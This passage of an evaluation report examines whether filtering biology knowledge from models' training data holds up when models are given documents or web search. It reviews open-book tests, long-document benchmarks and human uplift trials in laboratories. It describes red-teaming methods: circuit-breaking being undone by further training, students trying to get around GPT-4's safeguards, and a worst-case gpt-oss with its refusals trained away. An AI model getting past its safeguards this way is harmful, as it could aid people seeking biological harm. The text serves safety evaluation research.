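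A model that couldn't read anything would also fail this test, but results on LAMBADA, one of the general tests, help to rule out that explanation. In LAMBADA, a model has to supply the last word of a passage, chosen so that people can guess the word only if they have read the whole passage. The strongly filtered model scored 47.3% before circuit-breaking and 47.6% after it, according to EleutherAI, so its ordinary reading ability survived. Its score on a test of common sense fell from 55.9% to 48.0% after circuit-breaking, although the version with adversarial training scored 56.2%.

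LAMBADA doesn't show whether the circuit-broken models could still read a safe biology paper. All the abstracts in the open-book test came from the forget set, so the test can't distinguish a model that fails on the hazardous subject from one that fails on virology in general. The chart shows circuit-breaking only in combination with filtering. Filtering alone had so little effect on the open-book score that circuit-breaking must have caused nearly all of the drop, but the chart doesn't show whether it would work as well on an unfiltered model, which also has its own knowledge to draw on.

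None of the defenses that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood further training combined with supplied text, so for open-weight models the protection is thin.

### How hard were the questions?

O'Brien and colleagues describe the difficulty of their open-book questions inconsistently. In the main text, they say the questions are hard for non-experts without the abstract and trivial with it. But in their instructions to Claude, printed in an appendix, they asked for challenging, doctoral-level questions. The answer had to be in the source text, but finding it was supposed to require deep understanding and solid background knowledge. They didn't ask for questions that become easy once the reader has the abstract.

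The meaning of the result depends on which description is right. If the questions were as hard as the instructions required, the filtered models must have combined the abstract with a good deal of retained biology knowledge. That would be more worrying, because it is fairly close to the help a real user might want. If the questions were trivial given the abstract, the models mostly had to find the relevant sentence and choose the option that agreed with it.

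The main text is probably nearer the truth. The unfiltered model could answer only about a quarter of WMDP's multiple-choice questions from memory, so it's hard to believe that it had the background for a doctoral exam. The filtered models had less, yet both kinds did well. Claude was also given the abstract when it wrote each question, so the correct option probably often shares words with the abstract. A question full of technical terms can look very difficult even when one plain sentence answers it, and a model may find that sentence by matching words it barely understands.

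Giving some non-experts the same test with the abstracts would largely show whether the open-book result measures reading comprehension. If they scored nearly full marks, it would. The result would still be evidence against filtering as a complete safeguard, but it would be little evidence of whether a model can help with a task whose solution isn't written in the document.

### What small models can show

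EleutherAI warns that the models in this study don't follow instructions and often repeat themselves, because they haven't had the further training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot. The researchers therefore couldn't reasonably ask them to explain a method or find the mistake in a plan. Multiple-choice questions suit these models because a researcher only has to compare the probabilities they assign to the answers.

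Two other experiments in the study illustrate problems with that format. In one, O'Brien and colleagues added biology papers that Claude had rewritten to be false to a filtered model's training data, hoping that wrong beliefs would reinforce the filter. The scores often went up instead. False papers shouldn't teach a model correct answers, and the researchers suspect that training on biology-like text made the models better at exploiting clues in the questions. In the other, they directly altered the filtered models' internal activity. This was surprisingly effective at raising multiple-choice scores but didn't work on the cloze test.

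A genuine abstract also contains biological language, so part of the open-book gain might come from the same effect. That part is unlikely to be large, because the filtered models went from near guessing to nearly the level of the unfiltered one. A cloze version of the open-book test, or a control in which the model gets an abstract on the same subject that doesn't contain the answer, would give a better estimate of its size.

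The models could also process only a limited amount of text at once. They were trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words. An abstract and a question fit easily within that length, but a full scientific paper is several times longer.

Larger filtered models should also be able to use supplied text, since larger models generally read better. It's much less clear that filtered and unfiltered versions of a strong model would still perform so similarly on harder material. The unfiltered version might understand a difficult paper better because it had read hundreds like it, but a large filtered model might work out most of the missing background from the other biology it had learned. O'Brien and colleagues call for larger and more capable filtered models, partly to establish how the effects of filtering change with scale. A useful open-book test for such models would need tasks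 that are impossible without the document but still difficult with it.

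## How well do models use long technical documents on subjects they know little about?

O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could pick the answer when a short abstract stated it. A real user is more likely to have a long paper or manual, and a problem that the text doesn't directly solve.

Suppose someone buys an old espresso machine that has lost pressure, and they have its 300-page service manual. They need to find the page on low pressure and combine it with a table of valve settings in another chapter. They have to know, or work out, what a solenoid valve is. If the procedure describes a slightly different machine, they have to adapt it to theirs. And if the manual never mentions that the boiler must cool down before they open it, they have to realize that themselves.

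Using a long technical document on an unfamiliar subject takes five abilities: finding a passage, combining passages, understanding unfamiliar terms, applying a procedure to a new case, and noticing what the text leaves out. The best current models are excellent at finding passages. The evidence on the other abilities is patchier, and nearly all of it comes from testing ordinary, unfiltered models on harmless subjects.

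### Finding and combining passages

The simplest long-context tests hide one odd sentence in a long text and ask the model to find it. A harder test called MRCR hides eight related items, so the model has to tell them apart. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% on texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on texts of up to a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 73.8% at the longest lengths. Finding a passage in a single paper or manual is now a nearly solved problem, at least when the question makes clear what to look for.

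Combining passages is harder, especially for small models. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes three tests of Qwen3-8B, one of the models that Peng and colleagues used. The model retrieved a fact perfectly from texts of up to 28,000 tokens. At that length, it scored 90% on picking out the most common words, which requires taking in the whole text. But when it had to follow a variable through six steps, its accuracy had already fallen to about 30% at 16,000 tokens. Each figure comes from only 30 trials, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

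Frontier models do far better. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), the strongest model, from Google's Gemini 3 family, answered every one-step question correctly in texts of up to a million characters. It got 93% when it had to connect two pieces of evidence in the longest texts. But two steps isn't many, and *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) reports that several frontier models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, did well on basic tasks in long texts and much worse on harder ones.

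A model's scores on basic skills also don't reliably predict how well it does realistic work with long texts. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on basic skills, such as retrieval and multi-step reasoning, and on more realistic tasks, such as answering questions and understanding code. On texts of up to 128,000 tokens, the basic scores accounted for only 61% of the variation between models in the realistic scores. GPT-5.2 ranked third on the basic skills and twelfth on the realistic tasks, while Kimi K2.6 ranked eighteenth on the basic skills and sixth on the realistic tasks.

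### One grammar book

In all these tests the models could read the text easily. To test models on a subject they know almost nothing about, researchers have used Kalamang, a language spoken in Indonesian Papua that has almost no presence on the web. Linguists have documented the language well, so there is a book for the models to read, and the subject is harmless.

Tanzer and colleagues turned this into a benchmark called Machine Translation from One Book (MTOB). The model gets a grammar of about 500 pages, a bilingual word list and 375 pairs of Kalamang and English sentences (*Cartridges*, 2025), then has to translate new sentences. The usual score, chrF, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short sequences of characters a translation shares with a reference translation, so a score of 50 doesn't mean that half the sentences are right.

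Early results seemed to show that a model could learn a language by reading about it. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first study's best score for translating into Kalamang was 45.8, from a model that could take in only part of the material. A person who didn't speak the language but had studied the same material scored 57.0. In 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could fit the whole book in its context, scored 59.1.

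But a grammar book contains both explanations of the language, such as how verbs show who is acting, and example sentences and phrases with their translations. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, separated the two by hand and gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller Gemini model. They used a variant of the score that also counts matching words, so their figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

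| In the prompt | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| No material | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The examples made up less than a fifth of the text but accounted for most of the improvement in translation. Adding the explanations did not help the model translate into English. It seemed to add 3.6 points for translation into Kalamang, but most of that gain disappeared when the researchers laid out the examples more clearly, with a word-by-word analysis. Scores also rose with the share of the test sentences' words that appeared anywhere in the prompt, and this alone could explain the small benefit of the explanations.

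The model translated better into Kalamang when it had much less to read. It scored 38.9 when the prompt contained five relevant examples from the book for each word of the sentence, about 800 words in all.

Kalamang was also a rather easy test. Aycock and colleagues point out that the original test had only 50 short sentences to translate in each direction. Shaw and colleagues tested a newer model, GPT-4.1, on both Kalamang and Kanuri, a language of Central Africa with millions of speakers but little digital text. GPT-4.1 scored 58.2 on Kalamang with all the material. On new, fairly complicated Kanuri sentences, it scored 13.6 with no material, 17.7 with a dictionary and a 373-page grammar, and 19.2 with the dictionary and only the grammar's example sentences.

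A linguist who knew almost no Kanuri scored 19.3 with the same dictionary and grammar. The model therefore did about as well as he did, and both did poorly. Much of what they needed may not have been in the books, although, as Shaw and colleagues note, similar scores don't prove that the model got everything out of them.

### Rules without examples

Aycock and colleagues found no evidence that models could use grammatical explanations to translate. Newer models can do so to some extent. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (Petty, Goe and Linzen, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on pairs of invented languages that no model could have seen before. GPT-5 received the complete rules but no example translations, and a translation counted as correct only if every word matched.

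GPT-5 translated almost perfectly with the smallest sets of rules and the shortest sentences. Its accuracy fell sharply as the number of rules approached the several thousand needed to model a human language, and it also fell for sentences of more than about 20 words. Differences in word order between the two languages had almost no effect on accuracy. The most common mistakes were choosing the wrong word from the vocabulary, leaving a word untranslated and omitting a word. The model apparently applied the grammar correctly but got details wrong. Better retrieval might reduce these mistakes, and retrieval has improved a great deal since GPT-5.

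Real explanations are messier than these rules, in which every word has exactly one counterpart. *Reasoning over Grammar* (Pei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested open-weight models of up to 31 billion parameters on two real languages, Xibe in China and Chintang in Nepal. The researchers gave each model the relevant grammar rules either as a plain list or as a step-by-step analysis of the sentence with blanks for the model to fill in. Both forms contained the same information, but the analysis raised one small model's translations of Chintang by 23 points on a 100-point quality rating. When the researchers instead trained models to write such analyses, the models learned the format but often got the content wrong.

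So these models could follow a worked analysis much better than they could produce one. The analyses in the prompt came from sentences that linguists had already annotated, so an expert had done the hard part of deciding which rule applies where. The choice of document is therefore important in an open-book evaluation. A text full of worked cases close to the user's problem may help a model far more than a longer and more authoritative text that only states the principles. An evaluator who tries only one kind of text could easily misjudge how much a document can help the model.

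### Applying a new procedure

In *CL-bench*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what they call context learning, a broader skill than translation. The model must take new knowledge from a document and use it to solve a realistic problem. Experts wrote 500 sets of documents containing invented, altered or very obscure material, such as the laws of a fictional country, the syntax of a new programming language or the manual for an unknown product. They then wrote 1,899 tasks that depend on this material.

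The ten models that Dou and colleagues tested solved 17.2% of the tasks on average when given the documents, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. Without the documents, one model solved less than 1%. The models did worse as the text got longer, but length alone can't explain the low scores, because the documents and instructions averaged only about 10,000 tokens.

One task used the software manual for a fleet of delivery drones. The user wanted an urgent delivery of hazardous goods in gusting wind and told the model to skip the safety checks by using a command that doesn't exist. Gemini 3 Pro noticed that the command wasn't in the manual and refused to use it. But the safe plan it offered left out the airspace clearance request that the manual required, and didn't specify which drone to send or where.

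Among GPT-5.1's failed answers, 55% ignored something in the documents and 62% misapplied something (many did both). Models may overlook relevant material in these tasks even though they can pass retrieval tests because retrieval tests specify what to look for, while here the model had to realize for itself that a rule on another page applied. Models did better when they could look up an explicit provision and apply it than when they had to exercise judgment or work out a law from data. On tasks of that last type, including simulations, they averaged about 12%.

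The scores look worse than they are, because Dou and colleagues counted a task as solved only if the answer met every one of its requirements, and the average task had 16.6 of them. If a model met each requirement independently with probability *p*, it would solve such a task with probability

*p*^16.6

and a success rate of 23.7% would correspond to a *p* of about 0.92. Requirements in the same task aren't really independent, so this is only a rough guide. Still, a model that fails three tasks in four may be getting most of the details right. How reassuring the low score is depends on whether one wrong step ruins the user's project and whether the user would spot it.

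The score is also for models from 2025, and newer ones are presumably better. The tasks seem fair. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5% of the requirements it examined to the task or its documents, and found only 0.4% that a model couldn't have derived from them. It also tested twelve existing methods for helping models with such tasks, and they did little better than putting the full text in the prompt. *CLBench-V* (2026), a similar benchmark with charts, maps and other images, has separate levels for locating evidence, applying new information and learning new knowledge, which should make it easier to see where a model goes wrong.

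### Scientific papers and laboratory protocols

Models ran out of room to improve on standard tests about biology papers and lab work some time ago. Ho and Berg found that by June 2025 leading models had overtaken human experts on most public multiple-choice biology benchmarks, a group that includes questions about medical abstracts and research papers. Models had largely mastered ProtocolQA, a test in the LAB-Bench set that asks them to find mistakes deliberately added to public laboratory protocols.

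ProtocolQA is almost the reverse of O'Brien and colleagues' abstract test. The document is wrong, so the model has to know something the document doesn't contain. A filtered model might do well on abstracts and badly on a test like this. But Ho and Berg doubt that artificial mistakes resemble those people make in a real laboratory, and they point out that someone planning harm could look up the correct protocol.

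Newer tests are harder. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 60.3% on the LifeSciBench benchmark and 37.1% on GeneBench Pro. These scores don't show how much a model gains from being given a paper, because OpenAI doesn't compare results on the same questions with and without one.

### How much background does the reader need?

Every document relies on knowledge that its author expects readers to have. Even the one-step questions in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* depended on facts that the text never stated, such as that a vegan doesn't eat fish, which any large model knows. A research paper relies on hundreds of such facts, most of them much less familiar, and a filter might have removed some of them from the model's training data.

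In the Kalamang and CL-bench tests, the models lacked the particular facts but had the background knowledge. The Kalamang grammar is written for linguists, and the models that read it, such as Gemini, had almost certainly trained on plenty of linguistics. Models such as GPT-5.1 already knew what a precedent was when they read the fictional country's laws. The tests are therefore a reasonable guide to the effects of a narrow filter like O'Brien and colleagues', but they provide very little evidence about a filter that removes a whole field.

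Removing a whole field from a model's knowledge should make that field's papers much harder for it to read. Petty and colleagues' experiment gives a small hint of how much unfamiliar material can interfere. GPT-5 often translated correctly when the target language used the Latin alphabet. When the target language used Hebrew script with vowel marks, which is rare in training data, GPT-5 got every sentence wrong, although the rules were of the same kind and the prompt contained every word it needed. GPT-5 had trouble writing the script rather than reading it, so the result is only loosely comparable to reading a page of unknown technical terms.

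On the other hand, missing background can itself go in the context. A million tokens can hold several textbooks, and looking up a definition is the kind of retrieval models do best. It is less clear whether a model can learn a field this way. GPT-5 struggled with a few thousand simple rules, and the concepts of a science depend on one another in ways that the entries in a vocabulary list don't. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models were small and couldn't fit a full paper in their context, while the frontier models in the other studies had ordinary training. None of these studies measured how well a filtered model at frontier scale can use a full paper from the field it is missing. That is the case that matters, and any guess about it would be a poor basis for policy.

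A developer could test this without using hazardous material by filtering a harmless field, such as geology, out of a large model's training data. Testers would give that model and an otherwise identical unfiltered model the same geology papers, with and without an introductory textbook, and set them problems that the papers don't answer directly. If the unfiltered model did much better even when both had the textbook, filtering would be more useful than the abstract test suggests. However, such a broad filter would also make the model useless to geologists who had no documents to give it.

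### What documents leave out

The documents also lack some knowledge. A bread recipe says to knead the dough until it is smooth and elastic, but a beginner who follows it exactly can still stop too early, because no sentence fully conveys how the dough should feel. Definitions of this tacit knowledge vary, but Ho and Berg describe it broadly as knowledge that is hard to put into words. They distinguish a bodily kind, which people acquire by working with their hands.

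The rest includes much that an expert could explain if asked. Papers often omit it because it seems obvious, space is short, or the authors never noticed what they were doing. An experienced scientist who reads that a step failed may know at once which of ten possible causes to check.

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test is meant to measure this kind of troubleshooting, with questions whose answers people shouldn't be able to find online. Expert virologists scored an average of 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. They had internet access, so the test was already open-book for them, but that access didn't help much. By mid-2025 the best models had beaten their score.

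This complicates the case against data filtering. If models can answer questions that a search doesn't settle, they are presumably reasoning from information scattered across their training data. A filtered model would have less of that information to supplement a paper, so it might do worse than an unfiltered one when a problem comes up that the paper doesn't mention. An open-book test would miss that difference if all its answers were in the text.

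Tacit knowledge that comes from physical practice limits how much any model can help, filtered or not, because neither a document nor a chatbot can practise for the user. Skeptics about AI and biological weapons strongly emphasize this limit. Ho and Berg think they may overstate it, because expert virologists don't seem to treat hand skills as a much bigger obstacle than others, such as access to a well-equipped laboratory. Some users will also have the skills already. A written test can't measure how much the missing practice matters, which is one reason researchers have begun running trials with people in real laboratories.

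## What does the model add if people can read the same documents?

A model with a scientific paper in its context can tell a user what the paper says, but if the paper is public, the user could have read it without the model. O'Brien and colleagues raise this objection to their own open-book test.

The objection is serious because uplift is only what a model adds to the tools people already have. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) includes public documents, search engines and ordinary software among those tools, so nothing in a public paper counts as the model's contribution. If O'Brien and colleagues' questions were trivial for a non-expert with the abstract, the models added almost nothing despite their high scores.

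Some dangerous information also seems fairly easy to find. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports that people searching the web found detailed technical papers more easily than the company had expected. It concludes that a lack of laboratory access or expertise is more likely to hold people back. A model that only repeats what is already online wouldn't help much with either.

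People can have a document and still be unable to use it, so a user could owe their success to the model even if every fact were public. The espresso machine owner in the previous section has the whole manual but may still be unable to fix the machine. A model might find the right page, explain the unfamiliar terms, adapt the procedure and suggest what to check when the repair fails. In a scientific field, it might also pick out the one useful paper from fifty that look equally relevant to a beginner.

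To test whether a model adds anything to reading, researchers could give two groups of people the same documents and give only one group the model. If the group with the model does clearly better, the model adds something that reading doesn't, but if both groups do about equally well, reading was enough. The model's own open-book score can't answer this question because it doesn't show how well people would have done with the documents alone.

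### Four groups and one manual

A full comparison needs four groups. Suppose 400 novices try to repair the espresso machine, and chance decides who gets the manual and who gets a model. These success rates are invented:

| | Without a model | With a model | The model adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the manual | 5% | 15% | 10 points |
| With the manual | 20% | 50% | 30 points |

The manual alone adds 15 points and the model alone adds 10. Together they add 45, so another 20 points appear only when people have both, perhaps because the model makes the manual easier to follow.

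Comparing people who have both the manual and the model with people who have neither shows a gain of 45 points. Attributing all of it to the model overstates the model's contribution, because some people would have succeeded with the manual alone. Testing everyone without the manual shows a gain of 10 points from the model, which understates the gain for users who have a manual. If the manual is public, the relevant figure is the 30 points that the model adds for people who already have the manual. If the objection were right, the model would add nothing for these people, and they would succeed only about 20% of the time with both.

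Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio of people's performance with the model to their performance without it. The model triples the success rate when people lack the manual (15 ÷ 5) but multiplies it by only 2.5 when they have it (50 ÷ 20). So the manual makes the model look more useful in percentage points and less useful as a ratio. The percentage-point difference probably matters more to someone worried about how many extra people succeed, but it is safest to publish all four rates so that readers can work out either measure.

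The ratio also has no finite value when nobody succeeds without the model. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that case as a warning that the model has given people a new ability. Documents can change this conclusion too, since a novice who scores zero with nothing to read may score well above zero with a good manual.

One recommended trial has three conditions: people with ordinary tools, the model alone, and people with the model. Testing the model alone shows whether people contribute anything or just pass on its answers. But ordinary tools include documents, so this design doesn't show how much the model's contribution depends on those documents. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), "uplift" most commonly means a change in human performance due to AI access, which also leaves unspecified what else people had to work with.

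### What the human trials compared

OpenAI's 2024 study is now mostly of historical interest because it tested GPT-4. Two later trials took place in real laboratories. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the US, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study for SecureBio and the data company Scale AI, tested novices on computer-based problems. In Amazon's study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), people wrote attack plans, which experts graded but nobody carried out.

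| Trial | Participants | Comparison | Time and tasks | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists with PhDs, 50 students | Internet, or internet plus GPT-4 | Five written tasks, about 3 hours in all | On a 10-point accuracy scale, the model added 0.88 for experts and 0.25 for students (not significant) |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues, 2025 | 10 laboratory employees with no experience of biology experiments | Internet, or internet plus ChatGPT o1 | A three-day procedure with harmless bacteria | On the first attempt, 1 of 5 succeeded without the model and 3 of 5 with it |
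| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices | Internet, or internet plus mid-2025 models | Laboratory tasks over 8 weeks | 6.6% completed the core tasks without models and 5.2% with them (not significant) |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 novices | Internet only, or access to several mid-2025 models | Eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest | Accuracy was about 5% without models and 17% with them |
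| Gupta and colleagues, 2026 | 527 people with little or no relevant training | Web search, or an unreleased model | Written plans, in one or two sessions of 4 to 6 hours | The model made a material difference for one of four weapon types |

In all five trials, the people without a model could search the internet for public documents. This partly answers the objection, because anything the model added was on top of what people could find and understand for themselves. But the model may have helped people find the right document or helped them use it, and a trial with only an internet control group can't separate these two effects.

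OpenAI's study also gave experts and students different versions of GPT-4. The experts had a special version that answered risky questions directly, while the students had the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get around its safeguards. The experts' larger gain may therefore reflect the version they used rather than their expertise. Neither version could fetch documents from the web. OpenAI notes that the difference in accuracy would have been statistically significant if it had tested only total accuracy, but testing many separate outcomes required a stricter threshold.

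### In the laboratory

The Los Alamos pilot was too small to measure uplift. If the model made no difference and the same four people would have succeeded in either group, a random split would still put at least three of them in the model's group about a quarter of the time. The researchers also offered expert help to anyone who got stuck. The paper reports that, after a second attempt, three out of five people had succeeded without the model and four out of five with it, but its description of the group without the model accounts for only two successes.

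The pilot is more useful for its observations of how people worked. An earlier version of ChatGPT that could use video and audio kept telling volunteers to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. The o1 model seemed to fix this problem, but some volunteers said that reading its long answers slowed them down. A short printed protocol might have helped those volunteers more.

Hong and colleagues' trial is much stronger. All participants had four hours of training in using AI, then worked alone through 39 four-hour sessions on laboratory skills related to building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The model group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the companies' usual safety classifiers.

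The researchers deliberately gave neither group a protocol. People had to work out a procedure and choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. The three core tasks were completed by 5 of the 76 people without models and 4 of the 77 with them. In the model group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and the model group got further on average in the other tasks. It also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

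Models were least helpful where people needed precise details. In a DNA assembly task, they often suggested wrong sequences and materials. People with models submitted their first orders sooner than people without them, but didn't order the right materials noticeably more often. Both groups of beginners rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, probably because video can convey some of the tacit knowledge that text leaves out.

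The main result is hard to interpret because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis pooling all the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

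The top of that range is still informative because it makes a fivefold increase unlikely for the novices, tasks and models that Hong and colleagues tested. Vaccaro and colleagues say a trial should be large enough to detect the smallest effect that would matter for safety, and they give a fivefold increase as an example. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. Hong and colleagues' results don't rule out a smaller effect that would matter when many people have access.

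### At the computer

Zhang and colleagues found much larger gains on problems that people could solve at a computer. With models, novices' accuracy rose about three and a half times, from around 5% to just over 17%. The paper's headline figure, that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, is a ratio of odds. Participants with models did better on seven of the eight sets of problems.

On SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, novices averaged 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with models, compared with 22% for expert virologists. Search engines and ample time therefore gave novices little of what they needed, which supports the view that models add something beyond access to documents. But the test favors models unusually strongly, because SecureBio designed it to be hard to answer with web searches.

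The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49.2% alone, while novices with models averaged 25.3%. A more skilled user could presumably get more out of the same models, so the average gain for novices may be well below what the models can offer. In this trial, 83% of the novices with models tried to verify some of the output, but a novice may not be able to tell whether the check has worked.

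When Zhang and colleagues asked what kind of help was most useful, explaining concepts accounted for 35% of responses and finding information for 25%. Giving everyone the right documents would make help with finding information less important but wouldn't remove the need for explanations. But these percentages reflect people's impressions. The researchers' analysis of written responses suggests that correcting major errors may have contributed more to the improvement than explanations did.

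### The task where both groups had the paper

In one of these trials, Zhang and colleagues did give both groups the same document, the published paper on which a long virology design exercise was based. Participants had two hours to study it, then worked through the exercise's six parts over up to 11 more hours. The group without models scored 58.2% and the group with models 53.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

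This was the only set of problems on which models gave no overall advantage. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this was because participants already had the key paper and didn't need to find the right source. If so, the result supports the objection, because novices with the paper did well enough without a model.

The explanation is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak. Only about 15 people did the exercise. If individual scores typically fell about 20 points from their group's average, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be roughly 20 points either way, so the exercise could have missed a large benefit or a large harm. Results also varied by part, with people who had models doing significantly better on the fourth and those without doing better on the second, third and fifth.

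The exercise also had no group without the paper, so it covers only the bottom row of the espresso table, and nobody knows whether models would have helped in the top row. The other sets of problems can't fill that gap, because they tested different things and mostly different people. The closest comparison is a coding task whose participants came from the same technically trained group. They averaged 77.8% with models and 16.7% without, so this kind of participant could benefit from a model. But both groups scored zero on another coding task from the same benchmark, so the benefit also depends on the task.

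Two details of the exercise make the result harder to interpret. The instructions accidentally left out a required section, and the researchers had to grade the last part on seven criteria instead of ten. The researchers also didn't give the models the paper. If some participants read it but never shared it with a model, their assistant was still closed-book, which isn't quite what an open-book evaluation is supposed to test.

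The result does show that the choice of document can matter a great deal. Researchers had already selected the ideal paper, while a real novice might spend days reading the wrong ones. Comparing the model with a control group that has the ideal paper therefore leaves out any help the model gives in finding and choosing sources, which a comparison with an internet-only group would count. Both comparisons are useful, but readers need to know which one produced the figure.

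### Revising a plan that already exists

In the Amazon trial, one group wrote plans with web search, another wrote them with the model, and a third wrote them without the model, then returned for a second session to improve them with it. Experts who didn't know which plans had involved the model graded them for accuracy, completeness and chance of success.

Gupta and colleagues counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant and was at least 10% of the grading scale. It also had to appear both when people planned from scratch and when they revised. Only the improvement in plans for radiological weapons met this standard, and biological plans gave the least cause for concern. The company then changed the model's training and its content filters, and the model no longer crossed the threshold in a repeat test.

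Revision resembles an open-book task because people start with written material that the model can work on. The results suggest that this can change the model's effect. With chemical weapons, the model improved some practical aspects of existing plans but not the science. In at least one of the four areas, writing from scratch and revising produced statistically significant changes in opposite directions, which a trial that tested only new plans would have missed.

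However, people revised their own first attempts, mistakes included, and these are very different from a published paper. Nobody revised a plan without the model, so some of the improvement could have come from four extra hours and a second look. The revision results alone therefore can't show how much the model contributed. The final verdict avoids this problem because it also requires people to do better when planning from scratch, but this means it misses cases where a model is good only at improving something that already exists.

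### Experts and newer models

Most of this evidence is about novices, who need the most help with documents. Experts need less explanation but may be better at noticing wrong answers and asking useful follow-up questions. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that experts in neighboring fields may use AI to bridge gaps in their knowledge. A chemist, for example, already knows how to work in a laboratory and can probably read a biology paper with some help. Documents and a model together might help such a person more than they would help a beginner or a specialist.

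The few controlled trials with experts are small or old. Gupta and colleagues' survey of earlier work includes two Anthropic trials. In the 2024 trial, 30 experts using Claude 3 gained no significant advantage. In the 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4, which had only 8 to 10 people per condition, people with the model did 2.53 times as well as those without it. Zhang and colleagues describe the 2025 trial as a novice trial and say it contributed to the decision to release the model under stricter protections. A researcher from Hong and colleagues' trial argues in a 2026 post for METR, an independent AI evaluator, that researchers should start piloting trials with experts now. These will be harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define.

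Both studies also used older models. Hong and colleagues' participants began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and got GPT-5 only about two weeks before the end. According to METR, four new frontier models came out during the trial. Zhang and colleagues used models from the same period. All of these are more than a year older than GPT-6.2 Astra, and models have since become much better at finding information in long documents. A model could therefore add more now for someone with a large pile of papers, even if it adds little for someone who already has the right page.

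As models improve, the people using them may not improve as much. In Hong and colleagues' trial, participants who used models more weren't significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, and 40% of the model group never uploaded an image. People may learn to use the tools better, or developers may build products that require less skill. METR says researchers don't yet know whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the effects of AI outside the laboratory.

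### A trial that would settle more of it

The missing trial would use a harmless task and all four groups. Researchers could give people a folder of perhaps a hundred documents instead of one perfect paper. Only a few of the documents would be useful, and none would give a complete solution. People would have to choose, understand and adapt what they read, and a model could help with each step. The researchers would also need to make sure the model could read the folder. All four groups should have the same internet access, because otherwise some people without the folder might find its contents online while others could not.

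The trial would have to be large. With the invented success rates for the espresso machine and 75 people in each of four groups, the 30-point gain among people with the manual would have a margin of error of about 15 points. The extra 20 points from combining the manual and the model would have a margin of about 17, so even an effect that large would be barely distinguishable from zero. This design needs 300 people, nearly twice as many as Hong and colleagues recruited for a trial that cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. A computer-based task would be cheaper and could run for days instead of weeks, but it would provide less evidence about physical work.

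A task can be too easy or too hard to reveal uplift. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend a task that almost nobody can complete without a model, because uplift is hard to detect when most of the control group succeeds. But in Hong and colleagues' trial, hardly anyone completed the core tasks, with or without a model. Dividing the task into parts would help if people who fail one part can still attempt the next. For the espresso machine, the testers could give everyone the correct diagnosis after the first hour, whether or not they had found the fault.

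## Which existing evaluations give models documents or web search?

Developers give models web search in many of their biology tests. They supply documents they have chosen much less often, and they seldom publish the same model's scores with and without either kind of help.

A model that does badly with web search may have misread a good source or never found one. If the evaluator supplies the document, the failure must come from how the model used it. But then the evaluator has done the searching, and Zhang and colleagues' virology exercise suggested that searching can be a large part of the work.

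### The worst-case version of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss model. The released version refuses hazardous requests, but anyone who downloads it can train the refusals away, so testing that version provides little evidence of what a determined attacker could do. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore built and tested the most dangerous version they could. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but couldn't train such a model from scratch.

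The worst-case biology version of the model answered every question, had extra training in biology and could browse the web. The researchers focused on browsing because OpenAI's earlier work had found that it substantially raised scores on biology risk tests. Testing with browsing also makes sense for any open-weight model, since connecting a downloaded model to a search engine is much easier than retraining it.

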